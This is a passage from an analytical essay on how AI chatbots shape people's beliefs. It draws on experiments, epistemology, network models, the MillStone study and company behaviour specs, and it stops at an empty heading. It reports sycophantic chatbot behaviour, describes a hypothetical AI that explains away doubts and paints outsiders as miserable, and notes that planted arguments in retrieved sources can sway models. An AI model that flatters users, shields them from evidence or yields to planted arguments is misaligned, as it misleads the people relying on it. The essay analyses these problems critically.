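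The danger may be smaller than these results suggest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so an honest AI could leave people better informed than ordinary campaigning does. But both points depend on who runs the AI and how often people talk to it. A company that reaches someone every day could keep influencing them even if the effect of each conversation fades.

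The fading also weakens the case for optimism, since a true argument may fade as quickly as a false one. And on questions like the purpose of prison, facts often can't settle which way an honest AI should move people. An AI that asks questions has less of this problem because it makes few claims of its own. But its questions can still steer people, for example if it keeps asking what the victims of crime would think.

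### From paid sessions to ordinary use

These experiments show that AI can change beliefs in a single session, and that a structured conversation can make people describe themselves as more humble or prepare them for a better discussion. Most sessions were short, most participants were paid, and someone had designed the AI's task. Li and colleagues warn that their neutral questioner differs from commercial chatbots, which are built to answer questions.

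People rarely seem to use AI this way on their own. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5 per cent of users' messages in political conversations with AI. A person who wants help with a letter about her taxes may not want her assumptions questioned.

The effect on a population would be much smaller if few people had these conversations. In the humility trial, about 10 more people in every 100 improved reliably than in the comparison group. If one adult in 20 had such a conversation and the effect was real, about one adult in 200 would benefit. More would benefit if those people then influenced their friends, but nobody has tested this.

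Researchers could test all of this with a year-long trial in a few hundred workplaces that already give their staff a chatbot. They would randomly assign each workplace to one of three versions:

- the usual chatbot
- the same chatbot with an optional mode that asks about people's reasons and how an opponent might reply
- the same chatbot with an optional mode that sets out the best evidence and arguments for several positions.

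Using the new modes would be voluntary and unpaid. The researchers would compare everyone in each group, including people who never tried the modes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment shows the effect of offering people a certain kind of conversation, but the conversations also depend on the people having them. A therapist and an internet troll will have very different exchanges with the same chatbot. Comparing only the keenest users would therefore confuse the effect of the AI with differences in the kind of person who likes using it.

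A trial's main outcome should be something people do without AI. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 1,200 people in the UK to give reasons for and against their own position on a disputed topic. Opponents then rated the reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with the participant's reasons at least as much as with reasons from the opponents' own side. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding, so a trial would need topics on which people do worse, to leave room for improvement.

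Everyone would take this test on several topics at the start, at the end of the year, and six months after the new modes were switched off. They would also judge a mixture of true and false arguments, because someone who has become more open to everything has also become easier to mislead. Testing whole workplaces would show whether colleagues who never used the new modes changed too, and whether the range of views within each office narrowed.

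It would be good evidence that a new AI mode had lastingly widened people's worldviews if, six months after losing access to it, they could explain more opposing views to the satisfaction of people who hold them and were no easier to fool. Higher scores on a humility questionnaire would not be good evidence on their own.

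## What would healthy development of beliefs look like in a society that relies on AI?

Most people would call it an improvement if office workers learned to explain more opposing views and became no easier to fool. Judging whether a whole society's beliefs are developing well is harder, because people can hold accurate beliefs without knowing why they are true, or argue constantly without learning anything. Philosophers have proposed several standards, most of them long before chatbots existed, and each gives researchers something different to measure.

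### Being right, and knowing how often

Accuracy is the most obvious standard. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman judged practices such as journalism and court trials by how much true belief they produce. Accuracy matters largely for practical reasons, since a society that is wrong about which drugs interact will poison some patients even if its citizens argue well.

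Calibration means that people's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 70 per cent sure of things, about 70 per cent of them are true. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, measures accuracy and calibration together:

Brier score = the average of (*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One says she is 70 per cent sure every time, and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The other says he is 99 per cent sure every time, and scores about 0.29. They make the same number of mistakes, but he has much less reason to look for his. Sycophantic chatbots did this kind of damage when they made people more confident without making them better informed.

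Every year, researchers could ask a random sample of people to answer factual questions and make short-term forecasts, using AI as they normally would, and track the scores. But the scores would not cover questions without an answer key, such as what prisons are for, or reveal errors that everyone shares, including the researchers.

### Openness to correction

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Peirce described four ways of settling an opinion. In the method of tenacity, people repeat what they already believe and avoid anything that might disturb it. A friend begged Peirce not to read a newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. In the method of authority, an institution repeats its beliefs to everyone and keeps them from anything that might disturb those beliefs. In the "a priori" method, people talk until they agree on what seems reasonable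 to them, which Peirce thought made belief a matter of fashion, like taste. In the method of science, people settle opinions by checking them against something that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

Peirce pointed out that only the method of science has a right and a wrong way to follow it. Someone who only wants to keep a belief is correct by their own method whatever they do to keep it, while someone who wants the belief to fit the facts can discover that they have gone about it badly.

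Karl Popper came to a related standard in 1919. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler. Once they had studied one of these theories, they saw confirmation of it everywhere and could readily explain why others disagreed. Einstein's theory of gravity impressed Popper more because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured this during an eclipse that year could have found a different figure. By this standard, a belief is open to correction if the people who hold it can name something that would count against it and would notice if it happened.

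Researchers could test whether people respond to the quality of evidence by giving some people sound evidence against a belief they hold, giving others similar-looking evidence with a serious flaw, and comparing how much each group's beliefs change. This would be a better measure than counting how often people change their minds, since gullible people do so often. Researchers could also study real corrections, for example by counting how many months AI systems and their users keep repeating a medical study's findings after a journal retracts it.

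### Disagreement from people who mean it

Mill warned that beliefs people don't defend turn into formulas. He also argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from comparing the two.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* argues that people need to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. A chatbot can produce a strong case for abolishing prisons in seconds, but its user decides when to ask and when to stop. A man who has spent ten years in prison might raise points she would never have thought to ask about, and might keep discussing them after she loses interest. Researchers could therefore survey people about whether they have recently discussed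 a disputed question with someone who disagreed, and whether those with rare views feel able to express them.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that it also matters where criticism comes from, because a group can hardly see the assumptions that all its members share. In one of her examples, from the study of human origins, researchers who thought men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted ancient chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering was more important, interpreted the same kind of stones as tools for preparing plants. It was impossible to tell from the stones alone who was right, and neither group was likely to notice its own assumption without the other.

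Longino concluded that a community of inquirers needs recognised places for criticism and some shared standards for judging it. Its members must also change their views in response to criticism, and not let wealth or rank decide whose objections count. Researchers could measure this by sending the same well-founded correction to newspapers, encyclopedias and AI developers under names that suggest different countries or parties, then comparing how often it leads to a change.

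### Explaining, checking and recovering

Nobody can check everything they believe. For most beliefs, it may be enough that some people can check them and everyone else has good grounds for trusting those people. Suppose an AI is wrong about a common drug, and ten pharmacists each have a 20 per cent chance of spotting the error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten check by asking the same AI, the chance could be close to zero.

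This standard therefore needs two measurements. Researchers could ask ordinary people to explain some of their beliefs without AI, giving the main reasons for each belief and the best objection to it. For subjects where mistakes are dangerous, they could also count the specialists who could recognise a wrong AI answer without consulting another AI.

A society may notice an error and still fail to repair the damage, because other beliefs and decisions already depend on it. Organisations could practise correcting such errors with drills, as they do for fires. With the staff's agreement, an office's AI would occasionally give a harmless wrong answer. Researchers would record how long it took someone to notice, whether colleagues found out, and how much of the work that relied on the answer was corrected. An office that did well would be somewhat able to recover when its AI was wrong, however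 accurate the AI usually was.

### Google DeepMind's framework for trustworthy AI

These standards concern people and communities, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ones to AI systems. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about trust in a kind of product their employer sells. They use "epistemic agent" to mean an AI that pursues goals related to knowledge without constant supervision and changes what people can find out. Such an agent might run experiments or reorganise an archive.

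| Part of the framework | What it would involve | A difficulty the paper acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Meeting agreed standards in each field, separating fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with new information | Most factual tests use narrow questions from fixed sources |
| Falsifiability | Showing the evidence for a conclusion, how much weight each part got, and what would overturn it | A model's written reasoning may be a justification it made up afterwards |
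| Virtuous conduct | Being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions | Models are often overconfident and rarely look for evidence against their own answers |
| Alignment with human epistemic goals | Serving a user's long-term understanding and society's shared knowledge | People and groups have conflicting goals |
| Surrounding systems | Signed records of where information came from, and protected collections of knowledge | The records show who produced a claim but not whether it is true |

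Competence includes understanding what follows from a new fact. An AI that learns there is a new pope should also reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. Falsifiability is close to Popper's standard, so an AI that called longer prison sentences a good deterrent would have to tell users what evidence would make it withdraw the claim.

The protected collections, which Marchal and colleagues call "knowledge sanctuaries", would contain basic scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them. If developers trained a series of models on one another's output, people could still check the results against a source independent of those models. But someone has to decide what belongs in a sanctuary. The organisations maintaining it would also need a way to correct mistakes without making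 it so easy to change that it offers little protection.

The paper leaves open how far an AI should go to improve a user's thinking. If a student wants that kind of help, an AI might ask what she thinks of her essay's structure before offering to write the essay. The right response is less clear when a user asks for a full, sympathetic account of the flat-Earth theory. A good answer would satisfy his curiosity but might also spread the theory. Marchal and colleagues suggest that every AI should refuse to incite violence or create a clear and immediate danger to public health. Beyond those limits, an AI would by default supply context and leave the user in control.

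The paper also suggests a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which people choose an AI by its philosophy, with clear labels and independent tests. This would respect people's choices, but even with accurate labels, a group could choose an AI that shields its members from doubt. The paper calls measuring collective epistemic health an open problem, so it has no agreed way to tell whether a society would be better or worse off as a result. It also notes that lost skills may take years to show up and warns that AI could change too fast for long studies to stay relevant.

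### When accuracy conflicts with correction

Two hypothetical societies rely on AI to answer the same 100 questions. Society A is right on 98 but cannot detect its errors. Society B is right on only 94, but its people find and fix half of their remaining errors every year.

| Time | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 6 |
| After one year | 2 | 3 |
| After two years | 2 | 1.5 |
| After three years | 2 | 0.75 |

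A would score better than B on a test of accuracy today or next year. B has fewer errors after two years, but if each error does the same harm every year, B's total harm falls below A's only in the sixth year because of its early errors.

B's advantage is much larger if the world changes. Suppose one of each society's correct answers goes out of date every year. After ten years, A has 12 errors and B has about 2. People in A might still believe that 98 of their answers were correct, because nothing in their society would reveal the new errors.

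But B's people may also make mistakes when they revise their answers. In an unchanging world, if they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of their correct answers every year, B takes seven years to overtake A and then settles at just under 2 errors, hardly better than A. If they wrongly overturn 2 per cent, B settles at about 3.8 errors and never catches up. Openness to correction helps only if people can tell good criticism from bad, so an experiment on openness needs to include both sound and flawed evidence.

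Live disagreement can conflict with the other standards too. Mill wanted people to keep hearing objections even to well-established truths, but Peirce thought that once real doubt has ended, further argument has no purpose except self-criticism. Debating whether smoking is harmful takes time away from open questions. AI makes a compromise easier because it can give the old objections and the answers to them to anyone who asks, without presenting the matter as undecided.

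### Slower groups that are right more often

Taking other people's opinions into account can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. The first three people say red. The fourth draws two blue and one red, but she knows the first person must have seen at least two reds. Her draw and the first person's together are either evenly split or favour red, so she sensibly says red too. Nobody after her learns about her blue marbles, and the group can settle on the wrong colour even though everyone has reasoned well.

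Experiments with people have broadly confirmed this, and participants who ignored the earlier announcements sometimes helped those who came after them. A woman who asks a chatbot for its view before telling colleagues her own may withhold information from them, as participants who followed the announcements did.

Kevin Zollman had found a similar conflict in 2007. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, he imagines four medical researchers who disagree about a new treatment. They put the chance that it is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it happen to get results that would be one and a half times as likely if it were worse.

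If everyone hears both results, all four estimates fall below 50 per cent, with the most optimistic researcher at 46. They all go back to the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have been about 56 per cent sure and would have tried the new treatment again.

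Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 trials for each arrangement. In a "cycle", each researcher saw the results of two neighbours. In a "wheel", one member of the cycle was also connected to everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone saw everyone else's results. The cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. In the sparse groups, misleading results reached only a few researchers at first, so someone was usually still testing the better option.

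An AI that instantly shared every result with everyone would turn a cycle, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, into something like a complete network. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that sparse networks help only when the problem is very hard, so it doesn't follow that societies should restrict what AI shares. The problem in Zollman's simulations was that hard. The old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. The better treatment would therefore work for fewer than half of a researcher's patients in about 46 per cent of rounds.

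When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better treatment's success rate to 51 per cent, the cycle's advantage in a group of six shrank to about two percentage points. At 53 per cent it was effectively zero, because only about 3 per cent of rounds were misleading. Adding more patients per round or more researchers also reduced the advantage. Where the advantage disappeared, the complete network was as accurate as the cycle and much quicker.

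Rosenstock and colleagues advise against reducing communication, because a real community seldom knows whether its problem is the kind that less communication would help solve. They also note that there are better ways to improve its chances, such as collecting more data. In his 2025 survey, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is, and adds that some ways of preserving diversity can polarise people. A society could keep communication open and still pay a few research groups to continue testing an unpopular option, which would preserve some of the benefit of isolation with far fewer of its drawbacks.

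### A contented community that avoids doubt

In a hypothetical valley, 3,000 people share a religion and an AI. The AI gives them good advice about crops, taxes and illness. When a member reads something that makes her question her faith, the AI gives her a reason to disregard it, and she feels relieved. The members are kind to their neighbours and say they are happy. They aren't very open to correction and have little active disagreement, but it isn't obvious that anyone should interfere.

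Peirce thought that a man who successfully avoids everything that might change his mind may gain more from his peace of mind than he loses by being wrong, and that calling him irrational only means that his method is not ours. But he expected the method to fail in practice, because such a man will meet people who think differently and realise that their opinions may be as good as his. He expected authority to fail too, because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. The valley's AI weakens both predictions, because it can reassure a member every time she talks to an outsider, and it can answer questions on every subject.

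The moral case for leaving the valley alone begins with toleration. Mill strongly disliked the polygamy of the Mormons of his day, but in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* he denied that outsiders had any right to suppress it by force, as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. Freedom of association supports the same conclusion. People may join a monastery that allows no newspapers, and using an AI to keep troubling news away seems no worse in principle.

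In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a whole society of such communities. He argued that no single way of life is best for everyone, so people should be free to found communities with whatever rules they like, try them out, and leave. The state would protect this framework without promoting any particular way of life. A community within it could be far stricter than the state.

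Another argument is that the outsiders may themselves be wrong. The people in the valley may preserve a belief or way of living that the majority has wrongly given up, much as Zollman's isolated researchers kept testing the better treatment. But those researchers kept collecting evidence and shared their results with their neighbours. If the valley's AI explains away every result that conflicts with its people's beliefs, they do neither, and their isolation is much less useful to anyone else.

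Children are the clearest reason for concern, because they never chose the valley or its AI. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives in the world, and saw that a community might object. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered what the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an "open future", which adults should not close off before the children can choose for themselves. A girl who has asked the valley's AI all her questions since she was four may never have met an objection that it had not already answered for her.

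Adults need to be able to leave their community, and a legal right to leave may not be enough. A man who leaves could lose his job, his home and his marriage. If his AI has also persuaded him that people outside are miserable and dishonest, he can't make a fair comparison. Nozick's argument relies on people moving between communities and learning which suit them, so it is much weaker for people who have no accurate information about the alternatives.

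The assumption that the valley harms nobody is also doubtful. Its members vote, serve on juries and decide whether to vaccinate their children. Preventing measles outbreaks requires about 95 per cent of people to be immune, so 3,000 people whose AI dismisses the evidence could endanger babies in the next town. This is a reason to require vaccination or to argue with the members about it, but not to take away their votes, since other citizens also vote on beliefs they have never examined.

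It also matters whether members know what the AI is doing. A founder who asked it to protect her from doubt has consented, like a patient who tells her doctor she doesn't want to hear her prognosis. Her daughter, who may think the same AI is impartial, has not. Adults who know about the shielding and can turn it off have a strong claim to be left alone, even if they are missing something valuable. Outsiders have much better grounds for insisting that the AI disclose the shielding to any member who asks, and that children meet people and ideas from elsewhere. Some closed communities might not survive even these modest conditions, and a society that imposes them should acknowledge that.

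### Who may set the standards?

A government that scored its citizens' beliefs and corrected the unhealthy ones would be using Peirce's method of authority. This is the paternalism objection, and it applies to AI companies as well. A company that decides how often its chatbot should challenge people makes that decision for a very large number of users, who can't vote it out. Mill pointed out that whether an opinion is useful is as open to dispute as whether it is true, and the same applies to a claim that shielding people, or challenging them, is good for them.

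Standards for how people form beliefs are less intrusive than a list of approved conclusions. A Catholic and an atheist can both be well calibrated and able to explain each other's position. But such standards aren't neutral, because some people value faith that doesn't depend on evidence. They can reasonably object to anyone judging their private lives by Peirce's or Popper's ideals. They have less reason to object to standards for how evidence is used in hospitals, courts and elections, where decisions affect people who don't share their faith.

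Marchal and colleagues want experts, teachers and community representatives to help set the rules, and want communities to have a say in how AI represents their knowledge. That would be fairer than leaving everything to developers, although participants can still agree on something foolish. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper suggested asking how people can remove bad rulers without violence, instead of who should rule. It seems sensible to ask similarly how people can remove bad standards of epistemic health. Whoever sets the standards should publish their measurements, let critics test them, and say what would make them drop a standard. For example, if communities with little live disagreement repeatedly proved as accurate as others and as quick to recover from errors, that would be a good reason to reconsider Mill's standard.

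### Widening or conversion?

Suppose outsiders offer the valley a different AI, and a year later half the people there have left the religion. The outsiders may say that they widened people's horizons, while those who stayed say that a machine converted their families. The number who left can't show who is right, because good evidence against a false belief and skilful propaganda would both move many people in the same direction.

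Popper wrote that studying his friends' favourite theories seemed to have the effect of "an intellectual conversion or revelation". The theories gave them much to think about, but afterwards they could see everything only in those terms. Someone whose view has widened can still see what made the old one attractive. A woman who has left the valley's religion could show this by explaining the religion in terms its members would accept, and by naming something that might lead her back. If she can only say that she used to be brainwashed, she may have exchanged one closed set of beliefs for another, even if the new beliefs are true.

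The same test applies to members who keep their faith and to the outsiders. If the outsiders want to widen horizons, they should also be willing to learn why anyone would choose to live in the valley, and let the members judge how well they have understood.

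## What decides whether an AI product narrows or widens its users' views?

The valley's AI protects its members from doubt because its founder wanted it to. Most companies don't have that aim, but they still have to decide what their training rewards, how much their product remembers, and whether it mentions views the user didn't ask about. These decisions affect how many views each person understands and how much people differ from one another.

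### Three answers to one question

A woman who believes that immigration lowers wages might ask a chatbot to confirm it. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a 2016 report that immigration has very little effect on the average wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. Where studies find losses, earlier immigrants are most likely to suffer them, followed by native-born workers who didn't finish high school. The economist George Borjas is more pessimistic. In 2003 he estimated that when immigration adds 10 per cent to the number of workers with a given level of schooling and experience, pay in that group falls by 3 to 4 per cent.

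The chatbot could answer in three ways:

1. A flattering answer: she is right, because more workers are competing for the same jobs, and Borjas's estimate confirms it.
2. A single verdict: she is wrong, because immigration hardly changes average wages in the long run.
3. A widening answer: average wages hardly change, but the best case for her view is that workers with little schooling may lose, as Borjas's estimate suggests. The disagreement depends largely on whether immigrants and locals with the same schooling compete for the same jobs.

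The widening answer could also give her a test case. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and many settled in Miami. David Card found that the pay of the city's less-skilled workers did not fall. Borjas later found a large fall among men without a high-school diploma, but the surveys he used included very few of them. Better data on that group would help decide who is right.

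| Answer | Accuracy | Breadth | Likely satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Partly true for some workers, misleading about the average | One view, which she already held | High |
| Single verdict | Right about the average, but omits who may lose | One view, probably new to her | Low, because it contradicts her |
| Widening | Right about both, if it weighs the evidence fairly | Two views and a way to choose between them | Fairly high |

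The last column is a prediction based on earlier experiments, in which people preferred flattery to criticism but found balanced answers as useful as narrow ones.

The answers also have different effects on a population. Suppose a million people ask, and half start with the opposite belief. Flattery leaves two camps, each surer of its own view. The single verdict brings people closer to the truth about average wages but gives them all the same view. The widening answer may also make people more alike, but each would understand two views.

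A plain verdict is better when no serious rival view exists, when delay is dangerous, or when someone has asked for one sentence. A man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin needs to know that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and a paragraph on rival views could hurt him. Even a one-sentence verdict on wages can include the exception: "There is little effect on average, but workers without a high-school diploma may earn less."

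### What training rewards

Rewarding agreement mostly narrows the views of individuals, because it makes the flattering answer more likely for whoever is asking. Rewarding one favoured answer mostly makes people more alike. Even a small preference among the people who rate answers can have a large effect. In a common form of reward training, developers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and the ideal result is:

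new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. Suppose a model starts its answer about wages with the average effect 60 per cent of the time and with low-paid workers 40 per cent of the time. Both openings are sound, but the first gets 2 more points of reward. If β is 1, training raises the odds of the first opening from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, so it appears about 92 per cent of the time. If β is 2, it appears about 80 per cent of the time.

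A larger β therefore preserves more variety, but it also preserves more of the model's original errors. A developer could instead give equal rewards to answers that are equally well supported, but this would require raters who know the subject.

The best real-world evidence that rewards matter is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, although OpenAI had changed several things at once. A company that stops rewarding agreement may lose some users, but it would probably lose fewer by giving balanced answers than by having its chatbot contradict people.

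### Memory and views nobody asked for

An AI product's memory of its users can preserve differences between people while narrowing each person's range. The evidence for limiting memory comes mainly from entertainment, since ChatGPT's memory barely changed its political answers.

A product could store a user's circumstances but not her opinions. It might record that she is a nurse with two children but not how she votes. She would have to repeat herself more often, and her circumstances might still reveal her politics. Memory could also help widen her views. If the product has a record that she has read Borjas, it can tell her about Card.

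Mentioning views that the user didn't ask about mainly affects the range of her own views. The best evidence for doing this is Leung and Urminsky's broader chatbot, which changed beliefs without seeming less useful. But covering more views leaves less room for detail. Five views in a 250-word answer get 50 words each, which may be too few to make any of them convincing. The developer also has to choose which views to include, and if millions of people hear about the same two alternatives, a third may disappear from public debate.

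### Showing doubt and sources

Showing uncertainty helps people decide which beliefs to hold tentatively, but only if the warnings are selective. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. Then 78 of the 80 unmarked answers are right (97.5 per cent), compared with 12 of the 20 marked ones (60 per cent), so the user knows which answers to check. If the chatbot marks all 100 as doubtful, the user learns nothing about which ones are wrong.

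Companies may be tempted to add too many warnings, because a warning protects them if the answer is wrong. Too few warnings are also a problem, because a confident answer gives the user little reason to look for another view.

Links to sources let outsiders find errors, which helps a whole population correct itself. They do less for the typical reader. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment, people seldom opened them. Describing the evidence in the answer itself would probably help more, for example by mentioning that Borjas's Miami result relies on data from very few men. But this makes answers longer, and a model can describe a source wrongly.

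### How much one opposing argument can change

Chatbots that search the web base their answers partly on the documents they find. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how much opposing arguments change a model's position. They took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, along with 517 arguments for and 498 against.

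The researchers asked each model to choose a side, using six neutral wordings of each question. They compared its choices when it received no arguments with its choices after it received arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority for one side, or equal numbers for both. They repeated every combination 15 times, for a total of 105,930 requests per model. Five models took the full test, and four others took a shorter version with ten especially divisive issues.

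The score for an issue is:

score = (100/9) × the sum, over the mixtures that reverse the model's usual position, of *w* × |*p* − *p*₀|

Here *p*₀ is the share of answers on one side without any arguments, and *p* is the share with them. The weight *w* is 3 for a balanced mixture, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 1 for a one-sided mixture. Suppose 67 per cent of a model's answers support a policy, and this falls to 14 per cent when the prompt includes arguments that are three to one against it. That adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

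On the full test, average scores ranged from 5.19 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On the divisive issues, they ranged from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3. These low scores don't mean that the models were unresponsive to opposing arguments. To score 100, a model would have to reverse its position even when every argument it read supported that position. A model that always took a side, but switched completely whenever most of the arguments opposed that side, would score only 33.

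When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, all its answers opposed the law. When one argument in favour was added, only 6.7 per cent did. For eight of the nine models, a single argument changed the answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points.

This suggests that a developer could easily widen some answers by including at least one opposing document among the sources. But the same sensitivity would help anyone who plants an argument among those sources. Triedman and Shmatikov describe their score as a measure of susceptibility to manipulation and take no position on whether a high score is good. All the arguments came from a reputable site, so the test can't distinguish a model that responds to good arguments from one that responds to any argument. Adding deliberately flawed arguments would help. The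 test also forced the models to choose a side, which ordinary users rarely demand, and companies have since released several newer generations of models.

### Does a second provider help?

Using several independent providers could reduce homogenisation and make mistakes easier to notice. The MillStone results suggest that the benefit depends on the topic. When given no arguments to read, the five models that took the full test gave nearly the same answers on 26 of the 107 issues, while at least two of them took almost opposite positions on 12. A user who consults a second chatbot may therefore get a very different view on military drone strikes, but is unlikely to get one on whether AI benefits society, because all the models supported the claim that it does.

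Arguments that persuaded one company's model also tended to persuade other companies' models. The correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for models from the same company, although Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correlated little with the others. An argument that misleads one provider's model may therefore mislead another's.

Checking a second chatbot's answer takes time and sometimes requires a second subscription. People might also choose a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case users' views would fragment instead of becoming more alike. A product could reduce both problems by showing a rival model's answer only when it differs substantially from its own, but few companies have a commercial reason to advertise a competitor.

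### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking. One reason it gives is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic says it wants to avoid "a homogenization of views".

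Claude's constitution accepts that people can depend on AI as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. On politics, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should also avoid deliberately vague answers, which the constitution calls "epistemic cowardice", so it can still give a plain answer to a settled question.

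OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, such as euthanasia, it should explain the context without taking a side, but it should clearly condemn slavery and genocide. On sycophancy, The Decoder quotes OpenAI as wanting its models to be more like "a firm sounding board".

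Many of these rules are only defaults. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude turn off balanced perspectives, for example to help people practise debating. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the spec's guidelines. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guidelines on objectivity and sycophancy among those that could be overridden in an earlier version. This flexibility has good uses, but it also means a company could build a one-sided product for a closed community on top of a balanced model.

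Another weakness is that the company writing the rules has its own interests. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany objects that the constitution avoids addressing conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to an environment people can trust. Such a conflict could arise when a user asks whether Anthropic's products are safe.

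### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, so a written rule is not enough. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific requirements, an average of fewer than three per requirement. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

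| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, although Guo and Wolfe note that the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The model that did the grading also received the highest score. People had checked the scoring instructions, but a grader from another company would make the result more convincing. The prompts were also short and simple, and sycophancy may be worse in long conversations where the user keeps insisting.

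An overall pass rate is a poor measure of political balance, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate The Washington Post's findings on that topic. Independent researchers could settle such disputes more easily if companies published their test prompts and full answers for each rule.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution. Its Constitutional Adherence evaluation covers seven themes, including honesty, according to hugobowne's notes in *Claude’s Constitution*. Such tests check whether a model's answers follow the rules, but it would take an experiment with people to show whether its users end up understanding more views.

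### Tools for checking claims

Some changes could come from outside the chatbot. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has sketched several tools to help people judge what they read.

"Community notes for everything" would show readers, anywhere online, when other users had found something misleading. Smaller versions exist, such as the one on X, where users write notes on posts. X generally shows a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This favours corrections that several camps can accept, so it might give divided groups a few more shared facts. But a correct note may never appear if one camp rejects it.

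"Rhetoric highlighting" would automatically mark language that is persuasive but possibly misleading. Anyone can already paste a speech into a chatbot and ask for this, but people are most likely to do so with speeches they distrust. An automatic version would also mark such language in speeches they like. Forethought expects politicians to respond with subtler language but thinks readers would still benefit.

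"Epistemic virtue evals" would let people compare AI systems on qualities such as honesty. MillStone and OpenAI's compliance test are partial examples, and both show how hard such evals are to design well. Forethought warns that people may trust an early, imperfect tool so much that it becomes hard to replace with a better one.

### Should governments require neutrality?

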